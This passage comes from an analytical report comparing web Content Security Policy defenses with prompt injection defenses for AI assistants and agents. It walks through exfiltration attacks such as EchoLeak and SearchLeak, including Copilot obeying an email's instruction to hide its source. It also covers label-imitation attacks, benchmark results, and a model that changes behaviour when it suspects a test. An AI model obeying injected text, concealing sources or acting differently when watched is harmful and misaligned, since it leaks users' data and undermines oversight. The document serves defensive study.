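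CentralCSP also graded the policies, and only 4.4% passed its security test. More than one in five listed a domain with a known endpoint of the kind that had defeated many allowlists in 2016. The company chose its own passing standard, so the 4.4% isn't directly comparable to Google's figures. The unsafe domains are more informative, because they show that site owners were still making the same mistake ten years after Google publicized it.

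### Nonces that sites use more than once

The nonce design depends on the site generating a new token for every page it sends. Golinelli, Bonomi and Crispo (2023), in *The Nonce-nce of Web Security*, tested whether sites do this. They crawled the 50,000 most popular sites, found 2,271 that used nonces, and requested the same pages again. Of those sites, 598 (26.3%) reused at least one nonce.

On 561 of those 598 sites, a visitor with a fresh browser session also received the same nonce. An attacker could then learn the nonce by visiting the site and include it in the injected script. Golinelli and colleagues regard such a policy as practically equivalent to permitting all inline scripts, though it looks strong in a survey of headers.

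However, the 26.3% isn't a bypass rate, because how easily an attacker can exploit a reused token depends on why it was reused. On 342 sites, the site's own software repeated the token. On the other 256, the software generated new tokens correctly, but a cache, which stores copies of pages to deliver them faster, gave several visitors the same copy. An attacker can read the token in a stored copy but usually can't change that copy. When they can't, the attack works only if the page also has a flaw that lets them add text later, inside the visitor's browser.

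On about 15% of the sites using nonces, the software repeated the token. That is a serious failure rate for such a simple requirement, but owners can check for the problem by requesting a page twice to see whether the token changes, and they can fix it themselves. The owner of an allowlist has no comparably simple test, because the unsafe content is on other companies' domains and can appear at any time.

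The cache problem is harder to notice because the site's developers may have followed every instruction. Someone else may have set up the cache to speed up the site, without knowing that the pages contained a token that must be different for each visitor.

### Page code that does the attacker's work

Even a fresh nonce doesn't help if the attacker can get one of the site's own scripts to run the injected code. Many scripts read parts of the page and act on them, for example by turning the text attached to a button into a formatted pop-up. An attacker can insert an element that contains no script but that one of these scripts will convert into code. The browser allows this because the script doing the conversion is legitimate.

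Lekies, Kotowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Code-Reuse Attacks for the Web*, looked for such code in 16 popular programming libraries and found that four contained code that could defeat a nonce policy. When the policy also used strict-dynamic, the number rose to 13, because many libraries create new scripts from what they find in the page and strict-dynamic makes the browser trust those scripts. Strict-dynamic made nonces practical for ordinary sites, but it also removed much of their protection against this type of attack.

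Only three libraries could defeat an allowlist, but this is weak evidence that allowlists are the safer design. Lekies and colleagues assumed an allowlist without any known unsafe domains, and the 2016 survey had shown that few real sites had one. The technique also worked against defenses other than CSP. Code in nine of the libraries could get an attack past ModSecurity, and code in 13 could get one past Chrome's XSS Auditor.

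The researchers crawled 647,085 pages to check how common the problem was on real sites. They simulated an XSS flaw in the pages and confirmed that existing code would run the injected text on 19.88% of the 4,557 domains. They call this a lower bound, since their crawler didn't log in or click on anything. The figure doesn't measure how many policies an attacker could bypass, because they tested only whether the page's code would run the text and did not adapt the attack to each site's defenses. On 73.03% of domains, they found at least one route from page content to code of the kind that could threaten strict-dynamic, but they did not confirm that each route was usable.

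In 2018, after this research, Google's policies still blocked 60% of the flaws on the sensitive pages they covered, so code reuse weakens a nonce policy but doesn't make it useless. Lekies and colleagues doubted that improving filters and policies one by one could fix the problem. They argued for giving developers interfaces that are safe by default, which browsers have since supported with Trusted Types.

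### Why the design mattered more than having a policy

To write a safe allowlist, a site's owner has to know everything that a dozen other companies serve from their domains, and has to keep checking. Nonces mainly require the owner to know which scripts belong to the site. Identifying those scripts can still be laborious, but the owner has access to the necessary information.

When an allowlist blocks a useful script, the quickest repair is to add another domain, which permits everything on that domain. The list for Google Maps Activities grew this way even though security specialists maintained it. With a nonce policy, the developer can instead mark the one blocked script, which permits nothing else unless the policy uses strict-dynamic.

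The protection a site gets from CSP depends on how its owner combines an allowlist with a nonce. If both are in the same policy, without strict-dynamic, a script needs to satisfy only one of them, so an unsafe domain on the list cancels the benefit of the nonce. If the owner sends them as two separate policies, the browser requires every script to satisfy both. According to Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo's analysis, a second policy of this kind could have stopped the two flaws that got past CSP on Google's very sensitive pages. A survey that only counted sites with a policy, or even sites with a nonce, would not distinguish these two arrangements.

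The evidence for nonces is less complete than the evidence against allowlists. Nobody has randomly assigned the two designs to similar sites and compared the number of successful attacks. The outcome data come from one company, and ordinary sites probably wouldn't match its results because they reuse nonces too often. Still, allowlists failed even when site owners had avoided every obvious mistake, while owners can detect and correct the most common fault found in nonce policies.

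Some ways around an allowlist depend on browser quirks, such as running an odd file as a script. The underlying mistake, approving a whole domain to permit one thing on it, is more general. A company that gives its email assistant a list of approved domains for links and images could make the same mistake if an attacker can receive data through any service on one of those domains.

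## Checking outputs and limiting where data can go

Output checks act after the model has read an attacker's text and possibly followed it. Like CSP, they leave the injection in place and are meant to keep it from doing harm. Their designers don't need to know what an attack looks like, but they have to specify what the assistant must not reveal, which addresses it may contact or which actions it may take, and this can be just as difficult.

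### Four kinds of check

Suppose a stranger's email gets an assistant to find a security code in the user's mailbox and try to send it out. Four kinds of check could stop the leak:

| Check | How it could stop the leak | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known secrets | Blocks output that contains a listed string, such as a password | Fixed code |
| Removing links and images | Keeps the code from leaving inside a web address | Fixed code if it removes every external link; removing only suspicious ones may take a model |
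| Allowlisting destinations | Limits the browser or assistant to approved addresses | Fixed code, using a list that people wrote |
| Checking tool calls | Refuses a call with the wrong form, or with an argument such as an unknown recipient | Fixed rules or a second model |

Fixed code applies the same rules whatever an attacker writes, but it covers only the cases its author planned for. A second model can judge other cases, but an attacker may be able to fool it too, as the tests of DeAction showed.

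Tool calls need checking even when the assistant can't display links or send email. Microsoft gives the example of an application that can write to public code repositories, where an attacker could read whatever it wrote. Microsoft also points out that an attacker who can observe whether a call took place can learn one bit of information from that alone, such as a yes or no. Checking the call's arguments wouldn't catch this, because they could be ordinary.

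### A test with three known secrets

Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared an output filter with several other common defenses in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). They put three secrets in a chatbot's standing instructions: an access token, a database ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker then tried to extract the secrets by messaging the chatbot, so this was a test of direct injection. The attacker sent ten separate messages per round and built on the ones that had revealed the most. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Google's safety filters switched off.

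A program scored each reply from 0 to 1. It added 0.30 for each secret in the reply, 0.10 for the chatbot's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the instructions. Any score above zero counted as a leak, so a leak did not necessarily reveal a secret. Each test ended when a reply scored at least 0.9, which is the score for all three secrets, or after 500 rounds:

| Defense | How it worked | Round in which a reply scored 0.9 |
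|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Pattern rules and a second model screened the attacker's messages | 39 |
| Security rules | The instructions told the model never to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags marked the attacker's messages as data | 84 |
| Instruction ranking | The instructions told the model that they outranked the user's messages | 247 |
| Sandwich | The instructions began and ended with security rules | 277 |
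| Output filter | Fixed code blocked any reply that contained text from the instructions | Never |
| All six together | | Never |

Deep and colleagues then ran the output filter and the full stack three times each, with 500 rounds per run, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks over the six runs, but six runs of 5,000 attacks make 30,000, so 15,000 is probably the number each defense faced.

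The sandwich defense shows how misleading a short test can be. In 25 rounds, only one of 250 attacks (0.4%) caused a leak, and it revealed just a fragment of the instructions. Over 277 rounds, the leak rate was 3.8%, and the worst reply scored 0.95. The attacker typically got almost nothing for a long time, then found an approach that revealed nearly everything at once.

Removing the output filter from the full stack let 23 of 5,000 attacks leak something, but none scored above 0.10. Each secret was worth 0.30, so none of those replies contained a complete secret in its original form. The remaining layers had each failed alone, so stacking them seems to have limited the damage considerably, but this was only one run.

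Deep and colleagues also tested three models without any added defense, using each model to attack itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst reply, which contained all three secrets. Claude may have been harder to fool, a less effective attacker, or both.

### Why known secrets favor the filter

The output filter had an unusually easy task because its designers knew the exact strings it had to block. The scoring program also searched for exact strings from the same instructions. The filter blocked any reply that contained a secret in its original form, and neither program would have detected a disguised one. A score of zero was therefore almost guaranteed if the filter worked as intended.

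Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs would miss secrets that the model had reworded, encoded or spelled out character by character. They also describe attacks on the other defenses in which the attacker learned something about a secret from the pattern of the model's refusals, without the model stating it. Their result is good evidence that an attacker can't override a string comparison with persuasive text, but much weaker evidence that the secrets did not leak.

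The researchers report no test with harmless requests either, so the filter's false positive rate is unknown. A filter that blocks text from the instructions might, for example, stop the chatbot from giving its own name. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells the kind of testing the paper recommends. But the paper's simplest advice, which requires no product, is to keep passwords and similar secrets out of the prompt and let ordinary software use them on the model's behalf.

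An email assistant can't follow that advice, because its job is to read private messages. Nobody can list in advance every sentence in a mailbox that would be harmful to reveal. Whether a disclosure is harmful also depends on who receives it. News of a planned merger belongs in a summary for the executive who asked for it, but not in a web address that sends it to a stranger's server.

A company can manage part of this problem by labeling its sensitive files. Microsoft lets customers prevent Copilot, its assistant for office software, from summarizing files with certain labels. Fixed code can enforce such a rule, but someone has to apply the labels, and Copilot becomes less useful for those files.

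Checking outputs against a list of secrets doesn't help when the harm is an action. For example, a payment to a thief's account contains nothing confidential. The check has to examine where the money or data is going, or what the assistant is about to do.

### EchoLeak

Copilot had several such checks in January 2025, when researchers at Aim Security found that one email could get past all of them. The attack, which they named EchoLeak, was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link. An employee only had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the attacker's email along with the company's own documents. Copilot's answer then contained an image whose web address included private data, and displaying the answer sent that data out.

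In its advisory, CVE-2025-32711, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the researchers got past each layer.

The first was a prompt injection detector. It evidently depended on injections looking like messages to an AI system, but the attacker's email read like instructions to the employee who received it.

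Next, code with fixed rules removed external links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing a link that Copilot's display software accepted. Akhavani and colleagues had found the same kind of mismatch in WAFs.

Copilot's CSP was the next obstacle. At first, the browser refused to load an image from the attacker's server because the server's domain was not on the allowlist. But the list did include Microsoft domains whose services would fetch an outside address on request. The researchers found one such service in SharePoint, which required the victim to accept an invitation, and another in Microsoft Teams, which required no action from the victim. The policy's designers had apparently assumed that data sent to a Microsoft domain would stay with Microsoft.

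Copilot also normally cites the emails it has used, which might have alerted the employee. But the attacker's email included an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot complied. This safeguard works only if a model already following an attacker's instructions still cites their source.

The link removal and the CSP both failed, even though they were deterministic defenses in Microsoft's sense, since they did not depend on the model's judgment. Fixed code applies its rule every time, but this doesn't help if the rule misses a way of writing a link or allows a service that forwards data.

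### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. Microsoft has published little about the repair. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe changes that strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some situations.

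The second change is more fundamental because it stops Copilot from reading emails from outside the company, so Copilot can't follow instructions in them. It also stops Copilot from summarizing messages from customers and suppliers.

In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that when someone reports a flaw, it also looks for variants. A year later, researchers nevertheless found a similar way to get data out of Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. Copilot's software made images in an answer harmless only after the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the allowlist, and Bing then fetched the attacker's address.

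Bing was already on the copy of the allowlist that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams but left Bing, which could be used the same way, on the list. Microsoft has since fixed SearchLeak as well.

The EchoLeak researchers, who now work at Cato Networks, announced three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. According to Microsoft's documentation, the environment for running code blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft had patched all three flaws by mid-November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

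OpenAI has had a similar problem. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that a flaw in ChatGPT's web page previews let data out despite Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts such leaks. OpenAI has patched the flaw.

None of these cases provides a bypass rate, because researchers publish the attacks that work and nobody knows how many they tried. Willison (2025) had already seen a dozen products with leaks like EchoLeak. He attributes these leaks to a combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Each fix to Copilot closed one way to send data out, and researchers then found another.

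### Tool calls in a working agent

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested fixed rules for tool calls in more realistic conditions than AgentDojo's simulated software. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and manage accounts, on a real machine with working email and chat test accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They tried 169 attacks, sent through emails, group chats, files, web pages and code repositories. The attacker had five possible goals, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox, switching off the firewall or transferring cryptocurrency.

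Without the added defense, the attack success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Email attacks succeeded only 2% to 20% of the time, but every group chat attack succeeded against all five models. The researchers attributed this partly to OpenClaw, which labeled emails as tool output but gave messages from anyone in the group the same label as the owner's requests. A better model might not have helped, since it would also have received a stranger's message labeled as a user's.

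Zhao and colleagues then added a simple pattern detector and a set of fixed rules that checked each tool call before OpenClaw carried it out. The rules could allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review, depending on the tool, its arguments, the destination and what had happened earlier in the session. If several rules applied, the strictest decision took effect.

Rules based on earlier events partly address the problem of unknown secrets. Once the agent has opened something sensitive, the rules can require review of any call that might send data out, even if no filter detects the sensitive content in the message. But an email assistant opens private mail in almost every task, so a person might have to review nearly everything it sends.

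With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defense cut the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero. The protected agent also made 899 tool calls across 123 ordinary tasks. The rules held eight of these calls for review and blocked one. These nine interruptions affected 1% of calls, but would have affected about 7% of tasks if each fell in a different task. The results don't show whether the agent completed as many tasks as it would have without the defense.

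Zhao and colleagues warn against treating the zero as a general guarantee. They wrote seven rules specifically for the benchmark, including ones for wallets, firewalls and email, which closely match the attacker's goals. The attacks did not adapt to the rules, and the researchers report no result for the rules without the detector. They also counted an attack as stopped if the rules held it for review, so the zero is correct only if the reviewer would have refused every such attack.

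Still, the test shows that rules of this kind can be practical. An agent rarely needs to switch off a firewall, and a rule against doing so doesn't have to cover the many ways an attacker might ask for it. The email rule was harder to make strict because reading and sending messages is normal work, and it usually resulted in a request for review.

### Allowed destinations that pass data on

EchoLeak and SearchLeak exploited the same mistake that had weakened CSP on ordinary websites. Copilot's designers approved whole domains to display some of the images on them. Microsoft owned most of those domains, so the designers were better placed than most site owners to avoid the mistake, but they still did not know or did not consider everything the domains could do.

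Leaking data through an assistant may also be easier than defeating a CSP that blocks injected scripts. The attacker needs only an allowed domain that forwards a request or lets the attacker see what it received, rather than one that serves something the browser will run. Varonis therefore advises companies to look for any allowed domain that fetches user-supplied URLs.

Such a review is feasible only if the list is short. The allowlist that Ravia published, which applied only to images in one company's product, had 29 different entries, 11 of which covered every subdomain of a site. Another 14 lines were duplicates, which suggests that nobody had tidied the list recently.

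A restaurant's booking assistant may need to contact only the booking system, so its owner can find out what that system does with the data it receives, but a general-purpose assistant has to open pages its developer has never heard of. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues against relying on a list of trusted sites because many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and because a strict list would produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them.

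OpenAI checks the exact address instead. Its crawler records public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations, and ChatGPT can automatically open any address the crawler has recorded. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user. The crawler is very unlikely to have recorded an address that the model has just composed to contain a security code.

OpenAI's approval of individual addresses resembles the move from allowlists to nonces in CSP. Both replace trust in a whole domain with a condition that the attacker's text can't easily meet. OpenAI's list can also grow very long without the usual loss of security, because each entry approves only one address, not the rest of the site.

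OpenAI claims only that the check keeps the address itself from quietly carrying private data, and says that a page ChatGPT opens may still contain harmful instructions. When an address is unverified, the protection can depend on how the user answers a warning. OpenAI sometimes shows the user the information that would be sent, which should make it easier to answer sensibly. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog, says the check stopped earlier attacks and made new ones more complex, but does not consider the problem solved.

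### Which output checks are likely to hold

The safest limits remove an ability altogether. Google prevents Gemini from displaying remote images, which closes that route whatever the model writes, and nobody has to judge which domains are trustworthy. The flaws in Lockdown Mode and in Copilot's environment for running code show that such limits can still contain mistakes. But a developer can test whether any outgoing request gets through, which is simpler than testing whether every permitted request is harmless.

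Exact-address checks are the most promising option for assistants that must browse the web, although there is still little evidence of how well they work under attack. Domain allowlists are likely to keep failing in general-purpose assistants. They make more sense for an assistant with a few fixed destinations, provided none of them forwards data.

Removing links from answers can work if the software that removes them interprets the text exactly as the display software does, and finishes before anything appears on screen. Checking answers for known secrets takes little effort and is worth doing when a secret has to be in the prompt, but having that check doesn't justify putting a secret there.

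Rules for tool calls are most likely to work when the call itself reveals the harm, as with disabling a firewall. They are weaker when a harmful call looks like everyday work. A user may want to send last quarter's sales figures to an outside accountant, but a stranger's email could contain the same request. A fixed rule can't distinguish these cases by the recipient and attachment alone. It must also take into account where the request came from, and designs that separate planning from reading try to preserve that information.

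## Marking untrusted text and training models to disregard it

A stranger's email reaches a language model in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions and the user's request. The software around the model has a record of which words came from the stranger, but the model has to infer it. Spotlighting adds this information about the source to the text, and training makes the model more likely to use it.

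### Three ways to mark a stranger's text

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested all three forms of the technique, each of which requires something different of the model.

Delimiting marks only the start and end of the email, so the model has to keep treating everything in between as data, even in a long message. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so the model doesn't have to track where the email began, but it has to read odd-looking text. Encoding is much harder for the model, which has to decode the email from apparently random characters while doing its task.

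The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each containing an injection that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents with no defense, the attack succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. A warning in the instructions made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero.

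The result for encoding is less impressive because GPT-3.5 Turbo may have ignored some injections when it couldn't read them properly. It did much worse on ordinary language tests when the text was encoded. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of the tests, and Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for models that capable. Datamarking did not measurably harm GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance.

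All these figures come from 2023 models and variations on one simple, fixed attack. The researchers advised against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can put them in the email. They assumed that the developer's instructions would eventually leak, and suggested choosing a new random marker for every request. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*ᵏ chance of guessing it. With five characters from a set of 20, that is 1 in 3.2 million.

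Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works, but they suspect that the marks help the model tell untrusted text from the rest. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers a less encouraging explanation. In tests that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email, the defense worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, which made the model less likely to recognize those phrases as instructions. This protection would probably work poorly against attacks in some languages, according to the paper. If this explanation is right, a random marker provides less security than the odds of guessing it suggest, because an attacker can look for wording that still works after the markers break it up.

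Later tests are consistent with that concern. Spotlighting did little to stop Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, although they reported a single figure for the technique rather than one for each form. Delimiters eventually failed in Deep and colleagues' test.

### ContextLure and the five defenses

An attacker can also leave the marker alone and give the model a convincing reason to act. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) studies an attacker who can read but not change an earlier, harmless conversation between the user and the assistant. The attacker picks a true detail from the conversation, such as a failed payment, and presents the malicious action as a way to deal with it.

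This attacker sends only one message and gets no feedback, so the attack doesn't adapt to the defense. On the other hand, most strangers can't read a user's conversations. The researchers tried the attack on AgentDojo against three defenses that change the prompt and two detectors:

| Defense | Success of the default attack | Success of the full ContextLure attack | User tasks completed under the full attack |
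|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 44.6% | 18.5% |
| Delimiting | 5.2% | 27.6% | 23.0% |
| User's instruction repeated | 2.3% | 21.6% | 26.0% |
| Warning in the instructions | 5.8% | 19.4% | 25.0% |
| Lakera Guard | 3.1% | 16.5% | 19.6% |
| "PI detector" | 1.9% | 6.2% | 28.2% |

Delimiting prevented almost four fifths of the default attack's successes but less than two fifths of the ContextLure attack's. Repeating the user's instruction prevented about nine tenths of the default attack's successes and about half of ContextLure's. This is probably because these defenses remind the model where the text came from or what the user asked for, and the ContextLure message contradicts neither, claiming instead that the extra action would help the user. Han and colleagues conclude that knowing the source of a fact doesn't establish permission to act on it.

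The smaller differences in the table may be noise. Han and colleagues don't report the number of cases, the confidence intervals or the model behind these figures. If each rate came from 100 cases, the 95% interval around 21.6% would run from roughly 14% to 30%, which is too wide to show whether a warning works better than repeating the instruction. PI detector's lead is large enough that it is probably real.

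The task completion figures are also hard to interpret. The undefended assistant completed only 18.5% of its tasks, while an assistant based on Qwen3.5-27B completed 67.4% in another AgentDojo test in the paper. The defense test must have used a weaker assistant or harder conditions. All five defenses raised task completion under attack, but the table has no results for tasks without an attack, where a detector's false alarms would be most harmful.

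The paper's abstract gives the 67.4% figure as ContextLure's attack success rate on AgentDojo. In the results table, 67.4% is the share of user tasks completed, and the attack success rate beside it is 33.8%. The number in the abstract probably comes from the wrong column.

The choice of model mattered about as much as any change to the prompt. Without an added defense, the ContextLure attack succeeded 11.2% of the time against GLM-5.1 and 41.1% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

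### Training a model to disregard orders in data

Developers usually train models to resist prompt injection by starting with labels that ordinary software attaches to each part of the prompt. In a design with separate channels, the model learns to follow commands only in the part labeled as instructions and to treat the part labeled as data as material to work on. An instruction hierarchy instead ranks the sources, typically with the developer first, then the user, then documents and tool outputs, so it also covers conflicts between legitimate sources, such as when a user asks for something the developer has forbidden.

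He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compare several ways to teach this. StruQ trains the model on prompts that contain an injection, using as the correct answer what the model should have done without it. SecAlign shows the model a response that serves the user and one that serves the attacker, and trains it to prefer the first. With reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks and receives a reward for good outcomes. If *U* is 1 when the assistant completes the user's task and *A* is 1 when it carries out the attacker's, the reward in their experiments is

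reward = *U* × (1 − *A*).

The assistant therefore gets no reward for refusing. A refusal is a good response to a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, but an assistant that finds an injection in an email still has to summarize the rest of the email. One weakness of the formula is that an assistant that ignores the injection but stops too early gets zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

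The labels can also be a weakness, because the model reads them as text and attackers can imitate them. In Han and colleagues' AgentDojo tests on Qwen3.5-27B, the ChatInject attack, which imitates such labels, succeeded 32.3% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's own attack. Software can remove imitation labels from incoming text, but it has to catch every version the model would treat as real.

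Training also tends to make models somewhat less useful. *PISmith* (2026) introduced an automated attacker and tested eight defenses on 13 datasets. It found none that both resisted adaptive attacks and kept the model highly useful when there was no attack.

### When a larger collection of attacks trained a weaker agent

Developers often run an automated attacker against their own model, then train the model on the attacks that work. He and colleagues tested whether more successful attacks make better training material, using PISmith and another automated attacker, RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks.

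Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on each collection, then attacked them with three methods that neither collection had used. They did the same with Llama-8B. The table gives the result for whichever of the three methods worked best:

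| Model and training method | Source of training attacks | Tasks hijacked, out of 40 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 11 | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | PISmith | 19 | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | RL-Hammer | 6 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | PISmith | 5 | 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 10 | 29.9% |
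| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | PISmith | 11 | 25.8% |
| Llama-8B, copying correct actions | RL-Hammer | 6 | 15.5% |
| Llama-8B, copying correct actions | PISmith | 8 | 16.5% |

The agents trained on PISmith's larger collections were easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons, but even the copy with 19 hijacked tasks had improved with training. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B.

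The evidence that more attacks made worse training material comes almost entirely from one comparison, Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning. For Llama-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer), and the results differed by only one or two tasks. For Qwen3-4B, one collection was much larger, and it gave worse results under reinforcement learning but slightly better ones when the model was trained to copy correct actions. The model with 19 hijacked tasks also completed more ordinary work than the one with 11, so it may have been less likely to abandon any task, including the attacker's.

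He and colleagues claim only that a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a more robust agent, and their results support this. They suggest that the automated attackers found a few tricks that worked and kept rewording them. To check, they had a language model describe how each attack worked, extracted the recurring strategies, and scored from 0 to 1 how well these strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training.

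PIPETTE gives the automated attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new strategy. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60. Against agents trained with PIPETTE, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and adaptive attacks succeeded on at most four of the 40 difficult tasks. After training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its ordinary tasks, up slightly from 61.86%. PIPETTE changed the training method as well as the attacks, so the greater variety of attacks may not fully explain these results.

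In the WAF experiment described earlier, the same program generated the training attacks and the test attacks. He and colleagues tested their agents with different attack programs from those used in training, which is better evidence that the resistance carries over to new attacks. However, a model with only four billion parameters wrote the adaptive attacks in their comparison of the two collections, so a more capable attacker could do better.

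### What developers report about current models

The largest developers now publish resistance figures in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. The tests differ so much that the figures can't rank one company's models against another's:

| Model | What the attacker could do | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, average over single queries | 0.21% |
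| GPT-6 Astra | 15 attempts per scenario, from a set of existing attacks | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.87% and 4.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI reports that resistance in its internal test of indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of successful attacks fell about eighteenfold. OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used for this test. It describes keeping attackers out of training for its jailbreak tests, but mentions no such precaution for the injection test.

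The security company Gray Swan provided the second test, which used 1,810 attacks from its public arena. An attacker making 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, down from 27.0% against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks already existed, so they weren't tailored to Astra. Astra also had other safeguards switched on in this test, so training alone may not explain the improvement.

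OpenAI also tested how the models responded to a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, while Astra never did.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes its figures for Sol and Luna from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. If they come from the same test as Astra's 0.21%, attacks succeed about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra, and about 20 times as often against Luna. A company that switches to a cheaper model in the same family could therefore lose much of its resistance to these attacks.

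The 0.41% figure for Claude comes from Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card and gives 2.09% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. It is an excellent result if it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded. If it is instead the share of single attempts that succeeded, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts would be 56%, though attempts are seldom independent. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

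*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next version's system card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and the June figures may not apply to them. The Gemini study of spotlighting dates from 2025, so its results may not apply to Gemini 4 either.

Models that recognize tests make all such figures harder to trust. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of its behavioral audits, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior. These audits were not injection tests, but injection tests could have a similar problem. A model might resist a planted email because the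 mailbox looks artificial, then obey a similar email in a real one.

### The missing boundary

In December 2025, David C warned against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because of how models process text. A database handles commands and data separately, which is why parameterized queries work. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Detectors, marking and training all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that is not built into the model.

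He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its powers. He accepts that marking and training make attacks harder, but advises developers to plan for the attacks that still succeed, and to consider not using a language model if they can't tolerate that risk. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, made a similar point six months later, saying that models have no reliable way to enforce different privileges for the developer's instructions, the user's request and retrieved text (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

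Hines and colleagues, who developed spotlighting, compare prompt injection to a problem in early telephone networks, which carried control signals and voices on the same line. Engineers gave the control signals their own frequencies, which stopped ordinary speech from interfering with them, but people learned to imitate the tones and make free calls. Telephone companies solved this by sending control signals over a separate network. Spotlighting resembles the separate frequencies, and Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to give current models the equivalent of a separate network.

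A system that only predicts tokens can still learn to respond very differently to marked and unmarked text, and the better-trained models evidently have. The missing boundary between instructions and data explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore an injection, but it doesn't determine how often the model will follow one.

### A marker compared with a nonce

A random marker, like a CSP nonce, should change with every use and loses its value if an attacker learns it in advance. A developer who uses the same delimiter in every prompt makes the same mistake as a site that reuses its nonce.

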